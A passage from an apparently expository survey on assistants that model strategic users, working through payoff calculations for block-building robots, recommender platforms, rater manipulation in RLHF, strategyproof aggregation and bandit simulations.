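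Neither can be negative, by the first and third inequalities. If a share s of users is strategic and the rest are literal, the strategy-aware assistant's average advantage is

s × gain − (1 − s) × loss

This is positive when

s > loss / (gain + loss)

The right-hand side is the *break-even share*. The formula assumes that strategic and literal users have each goal equally often. If gain and loss are both zero, the two assistants perform equally well with both kinds of user.

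In the grass example, the gain is 0.05 and the loss is 0.175, so the strategy-aware assistant does better on average only if more than 0.175/0.225, or about 78%, of users are strategic. This break-even share depends on the penalty for asking a question. If the penalty is 0.2 points instead of 0.1, the gain and the loss are both 0.1 and the break-even share drops to one half, even though the users and both assistants' inferences are the same.

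### The block-building robot with the wrong user

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building task, where the user places the second-to-last block and the robot places the last, allows a fuller calculation. Goal 1 is a square and goal 2 is an L. The payoffs below for mismatched pairs are new calculations from their published reward matrices, not results from their paper.

Let b be the probability the robot initially assigns to the user wanting the square, and suppose first that b is below 1/3. As calculated earlier, the matched strategic pair earns 2 on average, and the matched literal pair earns 2(1 − b). The strategic pair's robot always puts its block at the side. The literal pair's robot responds to a side block with a top block and to a top block with a side block, so it always completes an L.

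*Strategic user, literal robot.* The robot still completes an L whatever she does, so the average is again 2(1 − b).

Suppose the user is literal and the robot is strategy-aware. If she wants the square, which has probability b, she puts her block at the side and the pair earns 2. If she wants the L, both places look equally good to her, so she picks each one half the time. When she picks the top, the pair earns 2. When she picks the side, the robot completes a square and the pair earns 0. The average is 2b + (1 − b) = 1 + b.

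The gain with a strategic user is therefore 2 − 2(1 − b) = 2b, and the loss with a literal user is 2(1 − b) − (1 + b) = 1 − 3b. The break-even share is

(1 − 3b) / (2b + 1 − 3b) = (1 − 3b) / (1 − b)

| Starting belief in the square (b) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic user, strategy-aware robot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Strategic user, literal robot | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2 |
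| Literal user, literal robot | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Literal user, strategy-aware robot | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Gain | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Loss | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Break-even share | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.14 | none |

When b is above 1/3, the literal robot also puts its block at the side whatever the user does. The two robots then act alike, so a designer has no reason to prefer either.

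When b is below 1/3, the result depends on how common the square is. If it is rare, the strategy-aware robot can seldom help, and it often turns a literal user's L into a square. If b is close to 1/3, the literal robot fails nearly a third of its users, and the strategy-aware robot is better on average even if only one user in five is strategic. Across tasks with b spread evenly between 0 and 1/3, the strategy-aware robot gains an average of 1/3 of a point with strategic users and loses an average of 1/2 with literal ones, so it breaks even when 60% of users are strategic.

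The column for b = 0.3 also shows why it matters to compare the robots with the same user. With the user it doesn't expect, the literal robot earns 1.4 points and the strategy-aware robot earns 1.3, so the literal robot has the better worst case. But for a given user, wrongly choosing the literal robot loses 0.6 points relative to the right choice, while wrongly choosing the strategy-aware robot loses 0.1. The strategy-aware robot is therefore the better choice here for a designer who wants to limit the loss from choosing wrongly.

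A robot that knows the share of strategic users could use a mixture model instead. Suppose it sees a block at the side. A user who wants the square always puts it there. One who wants the L does so only if she is literal, and then half the time. The robot should therefore respond with another side block if

b > (1 − s) × (1 − b) / 2

which rearranges to s > (1 − 3b)/(1 − b). The mixture robot switches from the literal robot's behaviour to the strategy-aware robot's at exactly the break-even share. In this task it earns no more than the better of the two, because there are only two sensible ways to respond to a side block. In a larger game the best response to a mixed population may be a third kind of behaviour that beats both. If the robot knows the share, it can never do worse on average than either.

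### Control over the outcome

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that strategy-aware robots leave the user better able to control the outcome, regardless of how accurate their model of the user is, and avoid the overconfidence of literal robots. This is their reply to the worry that strategy-aware robots depend too heavily on that model.

The first half of the claim is true of the block task. When b is below 1/3, a user of the literal robot gets an L whichever place she picks. A user of the strategy-aware robot gets a square if she picks the side and an L if she picks the top, so she has more control over the shape. This holds for any user because it depends only on how the robot behaves. In this task, she gains control because the strategy-aware robot makes the same move whatever she does, while the literal robot changes its move in a way that offsets her choice. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac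 instead attribute the extra control to a robot that responds more to what the user does.

A literal user has this control but doesn't use it. When she wants an L, she doesn't know that putting her block on top would secure it, so half the time she ends up with a square. At b = 0.2, she gets the wrong shape in 40% of tasks with the strategy-aware robot and in 20% with the literal one.

She might learn how the robot behaves, though. Suppose one task is enough to teach her, she repeats the task with a new goal each time, and the robot starts each task with the same belief. At b = 0.2, she loses 0.4 points with the strategy-aware robot on the first task and gains 0.4 on each later one, so she is ahead from the third task. At b = 0.05, she loses 0.85 on the first task and gains only 0.1 on each later one, so she is ahead from the tenth. With the literal robot she has nothing to learn, since no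 choice of hers leads to a square.

Control also protects her against a different mistake by the designer. The third inequality in the ranking holds only if the literal robot has the right starting beliefs as well as the right model of the user. If the designer sets b at 0.2 but half the users want a square, the literal robot earns an average of only 1 point, while the strategy-aware robot earns 1.5 even if every user is literal. For any starting belief below 1/3, the strategy-aware robot does better with literal users whenever more than a third of them want the square. The reply is therefore a stronger argument about wrong beliefs over users' goals than about wrong models of how they act.

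### Better predictions and worse inferences

Milli and Dragan, trying to explain a surprising result in their test on human data, prove that a user model can be better at predicting actions from goals but worse at inferring goals from actions. Choosing between the two assistants by testing which user model better predicts what people do can therefore pick the wrong model.

Their proof uses two goals, three possible actions and nine records of what users with known goals did. The two models differ only in what they expect under goal 2:

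| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, goal 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| First model, goal 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second model, goal 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Second model, goal 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Number of records, goal 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Number of records, goal 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

A model's score is the product of the probabilities it gives to the nine recorded actions. The first model scores (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³ and the second (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵, so the first model's score is four times as high.

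We can score a model's inferences by multiplying the probabilities it gives to the true goal in each of the nine records after seeing the action, starting from even odds. Actions 1 and 3 reveal the goal with certainty under both models, so only the three records of action 2 affect the comparison. After action 2, the first model gives each goal a probability of 1/2, so it scores (1/2)³ = 0.125. The second gives goal 1 a probability of 1/3 and goal 2 a probability of 2/3. One of the three records has goal 1 and two have goal 2, so it scores (1/3) × (2/3)² = 0.148. The second model therefore infers goals better.

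The paper prints the last score as (1/3)(2/3)³, and Milli's doctoral thesis, *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (2022), repeats it. That score would be 0.099, which is below 0.125 and would contradict the claim. The exponent in the tables is 2, and the proof works with that value.

This example supports only limited conclusions because its result depends on inaccurate starting odds. In the records, two thirds of the users with goal 1 took action 1, two thirds of those with goal 2 took action 3, and so on, exactly as the first model predicts. That model infers badly only because the calculation starts from even odds, although six of the nine users had goal 2. If both models start from odds of one to two, the first scores 0.148 and the second 0.128, so the better predictor is also better at inference. The second model did better from even odds because its error about behaviour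 happened to offset the error in the starting odds.

The claim doesn't depend on that accident. Suppose a user presses one of two buttons, and presses the one that matches her goal 70% of the time. She uses her right hand for 90% of presses, whatever her goal. One model has the correct probabilities for which hand she uses but treats her choice of button as random. A second model is correct about the buttons but treats the choice of hand as random. The first predicts better, giving a typical press a probability of about 0.36, compared with about 0.27 for the second. But an assistant using the first model can't infer anything about her goal and guesses it correctly only half the time, while one using the second is right 70% of the time. A designer who compares user models by their predictions may therefore favour a model for capturing details that are unrelated to what users want.

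### How far a small error can spread

Milli and Dragan's claim leaves open whether better user models are worth the effort. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one. They consider an assistant that represents the user's goal as a list of numbers and picks the goal under which the observed actions are most probable. They measure the error in its user model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model assigns every action its true probability and grows as the model assigns too little probability to actions that people take.

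The discouraging theorem applies to continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible user who differs arbitrarily little from the model, yet the squared error in her inferred goal is more than half of the largest possible. The proof constructs this user by changing her behaviour at exactly the actions the assistant observed. Hong and colleagues consider such a user unlikely in practice.

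Their encouraging theorem excludes her with a condition on how behaviour varies with the goal. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as some part of the goal grows, it must not become more attractive again later. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla when her liking for chocolate increases. A number c measures how strongly the condition holds, and then

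average squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

A better user model thus lowers the upper bound on the error. This is compatible with Milli and Dragan's claim, because the error itself need not fall with every improvement in the model. The condition can also fail for strategic users. For example, a user and her assistant might share a code in which one button means a weak or a strong taste for chocolate and the other means a moderate taste. As her taste grows, the first button becomes less appealing to her and then more appealing again.

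Skalse and Abate (2024) analysed the most common models of behaviour, including noisily rational choice, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

The KL divergence also shows the risk of assuming a strategic user in the grass example. When the grass is allowed, a strategic user always walks on it. The literal model assigns that a probability of 1/2, so the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. A literal user takes the pavement half the time, but the strategy-aware model assigns that a probability of zero, so the divergence is infinite. If the strategy-aware model instead assigns the pavement a probability of 1%, the divergence falls to about 1.6, which is still more than twice the literal model's. The literal model's divergence is lower because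 it spreads probability over a wider range of behaviour.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) also finds that some wrong assumptions do more harm than others. It studies robots that are wrong about which options a person had. A shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging may have had no real chance to judge the cheaper one, and a robot that overlooks this will infer that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, her choice is the worst, under her true goal, of the options the robot thinks she had, and the robot becomes confident that she has the opposite goal. The paper suggests that designers who cannot avoid error should deliberately favour the less harmful kind. For strategic and literal users, the less harmful error depends on the task. In the block task, wrongly assuming a literal user does less harm at b = 0.05, while wrongly assuming a strategic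 one does less harm at b = 0.3.

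## Theory: users whose aims differ from the system's or from each other's

Every result so far assumes that the user and the assistant earn the same reward, so a strategic user has no reason to leave the assistant worse off. Many real systems don't fit this assumption. A video platform earns money from clicks that its users later regret, and a chatbot that learns from thousands of people's ratings can't suit all of them at once.

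When interests conflict, the ranking of the four pairings is no longer guaranteed. A user who adapts to a literal system still does at least as well for herself as if she acted literally, but the system may do worse than if she did. A system that models her strategy can use the model either to interpret her actions better, as in the earlier sections, or to change its own rules so that she gains nothing by acting strategically.

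### One user and one platform

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry study a single user in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*. The platform first commits to an algorithm that turns its beliefs about the user into recommendations. The user, who knows the algorithm, then chooses how she will respond to each item. From then on, the platform recommends items, she responds, each receives a separate payoff, and the platform updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The platform is a literal assistant because it assumes that her response depends only on the item.

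The strategic user predicts what the platform will eventually infer and picks the behaviour with the highest long-run payoff, after subtracting a penalty for the effort of departing from what a literal user would do. Because she cares about the long run, the platform can't discourage her by waiting to use her data. The model covers any platform that learns from people, including hiring tools and ride-hailing apps, whereas *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) deals with recommender systems.

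The main example is the viewer from the introduction who skips comedies she would enjoy, with illustrative numbers. A platform has ten horror films and ten comedies. It assumes each user is one of three types: those who click only on horror, those who click only on comedy, and those who click on anything. The viewer likes eight of the horror films and six of the comedies. She gains a point for each click on a film she likes and loses a point for each click on one she dislikes. The platform gains a point from every click.

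If she acts literally, she clicks on films from both genres. The platform infers that she watches anything and recommends all 20 films equally often, so she likes 70% of what she sees. If she clicks only on horror, the platform shows her almost nothing else, and she likes 80% of what she sees. The platform's click rate also rises from 70% to 80%.

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry prove that strategic behaviour by users never lowers the platform's payoff in games of this form. A literal user clicks only on films she likes, so she and the platform earn the same. A strategic user earns at least as much as a literal one. The platform earns at least as much as the strategic user, because a click is always worth one point to the platform and at most one point to her. The platform can therefore benefit even when its interests don't fully match the user's.

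The viewer's and the platform's aims have to match to some extent. If a click on a comedy earned the platform three points, the literal viewer would bring it 1.3 points per recommendation and the strategic viewer only 0.8.

### Data that mislead the platform

Even a platform that benefits from strategy today may suffer when it changes its algorithm. Suppose it plans to remove violent and offensive films, and these include six of the horror films the viewer likes and three of the comedies she dislikes. The table shows how often she would click under each way of behaving:

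| | Clicks only on horror | Clicks only on comedy | Clicks on everything she likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| After the change | 50% | 86% | 73% |

The platform's records show a viewer who never clicks on comedies and likes only two of the four remaining horror films. The platform therefore forecasts that her click rate will fall from 80% to 50%, and it may drop the plan. But she would switch to clicking only on comedies, and her click rate would rise to 86%. With a literal viewer, the same records would have given the correct forecast of 73%.

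Cen, Ilyas and Mądry prove that the problem can persist even when the platform's set of user types is fine-grained. Even if the platform can represent almost any pattern of behaviour, and the new algorithm is almost identical to the old one, there are strategic users for whom the forecast is about as wrong as possible. This version of the result requires the platform's payoff to vary by about the same amount whatever the platform believes. For literal users, the forecast error shrinks towards zero as the set of user models becomes finer.

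Adding user models can even lower the platform's payoff. The viewer clicks only on horror because the platform will then mistake her for a pure horror fan, which gets her the recommendations she wants. If the platform adds a type that fits her clicks better but leads to worse recommendations for her, this strategy stops working, and she may switch to behaviour that suits the platform less. A more flexible user model may therefore not be an improvement if it still leaves out her strategy.

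The obvious remedy is to model a user's payoff and predict how she would respond to any algorithm. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry think this may work in simple settings but expect it to be very hard on a social network, where users differ widely, know things the platform doesn't, and can respond in many ways. The platform also has to know what each user believes about its algorithm. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* describes a user who enjoys a cat video but doesn't want a feed full of cats. If she believes that only likes and comments count, she watches the video but doesn't click "like". The paper also tests in an experiment whether people act this way.

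Switching to a signal that users don't know about, such as how long they linger on a post, works only until they find out. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry therefore recommend removing users' reason to act strategically. They call a platform *κ-trustworthy* if a user can't gain by acting strategically and gets a benefit of at least κ by acting literally. The second condition matters because a platform that shows only videos everyone hates would meet the first.

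To achieve this, they suggest that a platform offer several feeds and let users choose, so that the viewer could ask for horror directly instead of hiding her taste for comedy. They also suggest making it easy for users to report when the platform has misunderstood them. They argue for both measures but don't prove how well either works.

How much this matters depends on how many users plan so far ahead. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) takes the view that most don't. It describes strategic behaviour as probably limited and, where it occurs, often cooperative, for instance when users try to help their favourite creators.

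### A system that chooses what to reveal

*Strategic Representation* (Nair, Ghalme and colleagues, 2022) studies a case where the system is strategic too. A user decides whether to accept items, such as hotels on a booking site, after seeing only some of their attributes. She first commits to a rule for which descriptions to accept, and the system then chooses which attributes to show. It cannot misstate them, and the number it shows must fall within fixed limits. She wants to accept exactly the items worth having, while the system's objective is to get her to accept as many as possible.

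They compare three kinds of user:

- The *naive* user judges a description as though it were the whole item.
- The *agnostic* user makes no assumption about the system's motives and follows a simple rule based on past data, which gives her a modest guarantee.
- The *strategic* user learns a rule that takes into account how the system will respond to it.

A small example shows what the strategic user gains. Two hotels have a sea view, but one is quiet and the other is noisy. A guest values a sea view at 1 point, quiet at 1 and noise at −3, so only the quiet hotel is worth booking. The booking site shows one attribute per hotel. It shows a naive guest the sea view both times, and she books both hotels. A strategic guest commits to booking only hotels that the site describes as quiet. To get her booking, the site then has to show that a hotel is quiet when it is. If the site shows her something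 else, she can infer that the hotel is noisy, so she books only the quiet one.

If the site were designed to help her choose well, it would show "noisy" for the second hotel, and the naive guest would do just as well as the strategic one. Nair and colleagues prove in general that naive behaviour is optimal when the system selects information in the user's interest. The minimum number of attributes the system must show also matters a great deal to users who aren't fully strategic. If the site had to show two attributes in the example, the naive guest would see everything.

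The maximum number of attributes a system can show matters more for strategic users, and Nair and colleagues find that the system can gain by lowering it. A lower maximum gives the system less choice over what to reveal, but it also limits users to simpler rules, which are easier to exploit.

### Many people and one model

Conflicts also arise when one system serves several people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to a robot that tries to maximize the total reward of several people, each of whom cares only about her own reward. Each person then has a reason to misrepresent what she wants.

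Take three raters who tell a chatbot's developer how long its answers should be. They would like 300, 400 and 800 words, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to her own preference. If the developer uses the average, honest reports give 500 words. The third rater can do better by claiming that she wants 1,700 words, because the average of 300, 400 and 1,700 is 800. In general, the report that brings the average to a rater's own target is

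report = (number of raters × her target) − (sum of the others' reports)

Fickinger and colleagues derive the same formula for a robot that learns from demonstrations. A common method chooses the reward under which the robot's own behaviour would match the demonstrators' on average, for example in how much time it spends in each part of a building. A strategic demonstrator exaggerates to bring that average as close as possible to what she wants. A computer can find her best demonstration quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't stop her. Fickinger and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks, partly by giving it extreme examples.

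In an earlier workshop paper, also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) found in a grid simulation that a person's incentive to mislead the robot depended on the other person's tastes. She did best with an honest demonstration when their tastes overlapped, but did better by misleading the robot when the other person cared about something else entirely.

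A strategy-aware developer might try to undo the exaggeration. If the developer knows that the third rater follows the formula, a report of 1,700 implies a true preference of (1,700 + 700) / 3 = 800 words, and the average returns to 500. But once she expects this correction, she reports 4,400, which the developer reads as 1,700, and the average is 800 again. Each round of correction gives her a reason to exaggerate more. If she and the developer shared a reward, she would want the developer to infer her true preference, so their reasoning about each other could converge. The correction also distorts an honest rater's report. If she truthfully reports 800, the developer infers 500, and the chatbot's answers shrink to 400 words.

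Using the median avoids this contest because no rater gains by misreporting. If everyone reports honestly, the median is 400 words, which is what the second rater wants. The third rater can't raise it, because any report above 400 leaves it unchanged and any report below 400 lowers it. Similarly, the first rater can't lower it.

The median works here because each rater has one ideal length and likes an answer less the further it is from that length. Without a restriction like this, a 1978 theorem by Allan Gibbard rules out most attractive methods. If nobody can ever gain by adapting to what others do, the method must be a lottery over rules that either let a single person choose or allow only two possible outcomes.

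### What honest ratings cost

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out what this means for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used way to train chatbots. Raters compare pairs of outputs, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind that raters prefer. A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by misreporting her preferences, whatever the other raters do.

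The existing methods they examined fail this test. In one of their examples, two raters judge two answers by two features, which we can call brevity and warmth. Answer A scores 1/2 on both. Answer B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on warmth. The first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. With honest ratings, A has a total value of 1 and B has 3/4, so the system picks A. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, A's apparent total falls to 1/2 and the system picks B. Her payoff rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the true total falls from 1 to 3/4.

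The damage can be much larger. A single rater can claim to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, and so push through an answer that is only slightly better for her and nearly worthless to everyone else. In the proof, however, she can claim a preference as strong as those of all the other raters combined. A system that limits the weight each rater can claim would be harder to exploit this way.

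Strategyproof methods, which make honesty each rater's best strategy, can fall far short of the best possible total value to the raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, no such method can guarantee more than 1/k of that total. By Gibbard's theorem, a strategyproof method must let one rater decide, limit itself to two outcomes, or choose between such rules by lottery. Suppose one rater decides, and her favourite answer is worth 1 point to her and almost nothing to the others. If her second choice is worth nearly 1 point to her and 1 point to each of the others, the total is about 1 point when it could have been nearly k.

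This is a worst case. If all the raters want the same thing, letting one of them decide costs nothing.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that estimates from each rater's comparisons how much weight she puts on each feature, then takes the median weight for each feature separately. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method picks the behaviour whose worst result across all plausible medians is best.

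The method relies on the strong assumption that the system can adjust each feature independently of the others, within fixed limits. The system then provides as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of the rest. A rater who likes warmth therefore can't gain by overstating or understating how much they like it.

When features come in packages, the median is open to manipulation too. Suppose three raters judge the same answers A and B, and their true weights are:

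| | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| First rater | 1 | 0.4 |
| Second rater | 0.5 | 1 |
| Third rater | 0.6 | 0 |
| Median | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Under the median weights, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.45, so the system picks A. The first rater prefers B, which she values at 0.75, compared with 0.7 for A. If she claims not to care about warmth, the median weight on warmth falls to 0. A's score then drops to 0.3, and the system picks B.

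Even under their assumption, Kleine Buening and colleagues can promise only approximate honesty, because errors in the estimates can make a small lie pay. If there are d features and each rater makes n comparisons, the most she can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The constant also depends on how well her comparisons cover everything the system might do. The shortfall from the best possible average payoff is at most roughly proportional to

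√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

where the second term also depends on how well the comparisons cover the best behaviour. The first term is the cost of using a median instead of an average, and it falls as the number of raters grows. The second comes from estimation error, and it rises with the number of raters. If the developer doubles the number of raters, each of them has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing. That is a poor fit for projects that collect a few ratings each from many people.

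The first term is also too optimistic when preferences are skewed. Suppose two thirds of raters slightly dislike emoji, with a weight of −0.1, and one third love them, with a weight of 1. The average weight is about 0.27, so emoji raise total satisfaction, but the median is −0.1, so the system removes them. Adding more raters with the same mix of tastes doesn't help. In a large group, the loss from using the median disappears only if the median and average weights are the same.

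### Making dishonesty expensive

Fickinger and colleagues try another way around Gibbard's theorem. They let people demonstrate their preferences through choices that affect them directly, so that a misleading demonstration costs them something. Each person then maximizes

β × (reward from her own demonstration) + (reward from what the robot does afterwards)

This β measures how much the demonstration matters to her compared with the robot's later behaviour, and is different from the β of noisily rational choice. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M and β is greater than M, honesty is optimal under any method. For a single choice, this is because dishonesty reduces her payoff by at least β, and the robot's response can be worth at most M.

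A smaller β still reduces the incentive to mislead. Suppose three people each choose one of three options, and the robot adopts the most popular one, breaking ties at random. One person values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two have chosen her second and third favourites. If her choice has no direct effect on her, she has a reason to mislead the robot, because an honest choice produces a three-way tie worth 0.33 on average, while choosing her second favourite guarantees her 0.4. If she also receives the value of what she chooses, she gets 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 by being honest and only 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 by misleading. Across all possible values that add up to 1, this direct benefit lowers the share of people who could ever gain by misleading the robot from 1/3 to 1/9.

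In a grid simulation, though, the strategic demonstrator became honest only when β was above 100. If a robot watches someone for an hour and then works for years, β is very low, because almost all of that person's reward comes from the robot's later work. The approach suits settings where people are doing real work anyway. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Tay would have avoided its trouble if it had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive posts have consequences for the people who write them.

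Honesty alone doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. If two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), the second option has the highest total value, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore design a procedure in which people take turns and receive a reward only for options they haven't chosen before. Each person then chooses options from best to worst, which reveals her full ranking. With M options, the best possible total is at most a constant multiple of √(M log M) times the total the procedure achieves.

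### Where the system gains from modelling strategy

In the hotel example, only the guest gains. The site already responds as well as it can to whatever rule she adopts, and it loses one of its two bookings when she becomes strategic.

The film platform gains from its viewer's strategy without modelling it, as long as its algorithm stays the same. A model becomes useful when the platform wants to change the algorithm. A platform that modelled her strategy would treat her lack of clicks on comedies as weak evidence that she dislikes them, so it would try out the new catalogue before rejecting it. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry's proposal would give the platform similarly reliable data without a model of each user's strategy, provided it removes the incentive to behave strategically.

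When several raters may exaggerate, a developer who knows this gains by choosing a better rule rather than by correcting each report for exaggeration. Such corrections work only on raters who don't expect them. Taking the median report, or using a demonstration with real consequences, can work even if the developer doesn't know which raters are strategic. The other raters also benefit, and the one who would have exaggerated loses her advantage.

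## Simulations: assistants with and without a model of a planning user

The theory ranks the four pairings of user and assistant by performance, but the sizes of the differences between them calculated so far come from very small tasks. Peltola and colleagues simulated all four pairings in a larger task, where the assistant has 100 items to choose from and 30 questions to ask. They also tested an assistant that is unsure which kind of user it has.

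### Learning from yes and no

Their assistant is a *multi-armed bandit*. The name comes from a row of slot machines with different, unknown odds. A gambler wants to play the best machine but has to spend money on the others to find out which one it is. A recommender faces the same problem. At each step it offers an item, and the user answers yes or no. It has to learn from her answers while already offering good items.

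With 100 items and 30 questions the assistant can't try everything, so it has to generalise. It describes each item by a list of features x, and the user's goal θ is a list of weights, one for each feature. An item's score, x · θ, is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. A literal user says yes with probability

P(yes | x, θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x · θ))

A score of 0 gives a 50% chance of a yes, a score of 2 gives 88% and a score of 4 gives 98%. Similar items have similar features, so a yes to one item also raises the assistant's estimate for items like it.

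The assistant picks the next item by *Thompson sampling*. It draws one set of weights at random from its current beliefs and offers the item that would be best under those weights. Early on, the draws differ widely, so it offers many different items. As its beliefs narrow, it repeatedly offers the same few.

### A user who plans her answers

Peltola and colleagues write the strategic user's problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. It has four parts:

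- the state is the list of items offered so far and her answers to them;
- her actions are "yes" and "no";
- the next state follows from the assistant's learning rule, which updates the weights after her answer and draws a new item;
- her reward is the score x · θ of each item the assistant offers.

The assistant's learning rule is therefore part of the user's decision problem. The model assumes that she knows this rule and can calculate how likely each item is to come next after either answer.

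In one example, ten items lie along a line and the relevant ones cluster around two peaks. The weights imply that a literal user would accept items at the lower peak about 60% of the time and those at the higher peak about 90%. The assistant first asks about item 6, which lies between the peaks but closer to the higher one. A literal user would say yes only 6% of the time, but the strategic user says yes because this makes the assistant more likely to offer something near the higher peak next.

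If she looks only one step ahead, the formula for her answers is short. Let m_yes be the average features of the next item after a yes, with each item weighted by its chance of being next, and let m_no be the same average after a no. A noisily rational user then says yes with probability

P(yes | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (m_yes − m_no) · θ))

The formula no longer includes the item on the screen, because the assistant has already offered it and the user's answer can't change that. A yes now means only that she prefers what would follow a yes to what would follow a no.

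This formula has the same form as the literal one, with β × (m_yes − m_no) in place of x. So when the user plans one step ahead, both assistants can fit the same kind of statistical model to the same answers, and they differ only in the features they attach to each answer. The literal assistant uses the features of the item it asked about, while the strategy-aware assistant uses the difference the user's answer makes to what comes next.

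### One question or several hundred

Peltola and colleagues illustrate the possible benefit with two unrelated items, the first better than the second. They don't specify the probabilities, so suppose a literal user says yes to item 1 with probability 0.6 and to item 2 with probability 0.5.

A literal assistant has to estimate both rates from noisy answers. After one question about each item, the answers favour item 1 with probability 0.3, favour item 2 with probability 0.2 and otherwise tie, so it picks the better item 55% of the time. After n questions about each, the difference between the two observed rates has a standard deviation of

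√((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / n) = 0.7 / √n

The true difference is 0.1. For the observed rates to come out in the right order 95% of the time, this difference has to be about 1.645 standard deviations, which requires n to be about 133, or 266 questions in total. With 30 questions in total, the assistant would get the order right about 71% of the time.

If a strategic user makes no mistakes, a strategy-aware assistant can learn which of the two items is better from one answer. A yes to item 1 makes the assistant more likely to offer item 1 again, so she says yes if she prefers it and no if she prefers item 2. The assistant accounts for this when it interprets her answer. A question about item 2 works equally well. The assistant doesn't learn how much better the item is, because her answer would be the same if the rates were 0.9 and 0.1.

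The advantage depends on how carefully she chooses. Suppose that a yes to item 1 gives it a 60% chance of being offered next and a no gives it a 40% chance. The scores that correspond to rates of 0.6 and 0.5 are 0.405 and 0, so a yes improves the expected score of the next item by 0.2 × 0.405 = 0.081. The formula then gives:

| User's β | 5 | 10 | 20 | No mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that she says yes to item 1 | 60% | 69% | 84% | 100% |
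| Answers needed to find the better item 95% of the time | 65 | 17 | 5 | 1 |

At β = 5, the planning user says yes to item 1 no more often than a literal user does. The last row also assumes that her answer always has the same effect on the next offer. In a real session, that effect shrinks as the assistant becomes more certain about what to offer. She then has less reason to prefer one answer to the other, so the probability that she says yes moves towards 50%.

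### A search with 100 words

In the main simulation, the user has a target word in mind, and the assistant searches for it by asking whether other words are relevant. Peltola and colleagues drew 10,000 words from Google's Word2Vec, which represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers, so that words with similar uses lie close together. They reduced each vector from 300 numbers to 10 and scaled all the vectors to the same length. They ran the simulation 100 times, each time with a new sample of 100 words, one of which was the target.

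A word's score was −4 + 8 × its similarity to the target, which is 1 for the target and 0 for an unrelated word. A literal user therefore says yes 98% of the time to the target, 50% to a word with a similarity of one half, and 2% to an unrelated word. The strategic user planned one step ahead with a β of 20. In each repetition, every assistant began with the same word, which reduced the role of luck in the comparison.

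Besides the total reward, they measured how well the assistant had learned the user's goal. They used the *concordance index*, which is the chance that the assistant ranks two randomly chosen words in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| | Literal assistant | Strategy-aware assistant | Mixture assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Literal user** | Baseline | Markedly worse than the baseline | Close to the baseline |
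| **Strategic user** | Better than the baseline | Best | Close to the best |

The four pairings without the mixture rank in the order that Milli and Dragan proved for best responses. Their proof doesn't guarantee that order here, because Thompson sampling is a good rule of thumb but may not be a best response.

The user's planning helps even when the assistant is literal, but how much it helps is less clear. The published version of the paper describes the improvement as marked, while an earlier version, which scored the words in the same way, described it as small. Both versions report a marked further improvement when the assistant also models the planning, and this is the improvement that matters to a designer. The assistant then finds relevant words sooner and still ranks the words better at the end of the 30 questions.

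Strategic answers help a literal assistant more when relevant words are rare. A literal user then says no to almost everything, which gives the assistant little information. A strategic user can say yes to a poor word to steer the assistant toward better ones. Peltola and colleagues repeated the simulation with scores of −2 + 6 × similarity, so that unrelated words got a yes 12% of the time instead of 2%. Planning then helped less with a literal assistant, but it still helped considerably with a strategy-aware one. They reached similar conclusions with data on 4,898 wines and 340 plant leaves.

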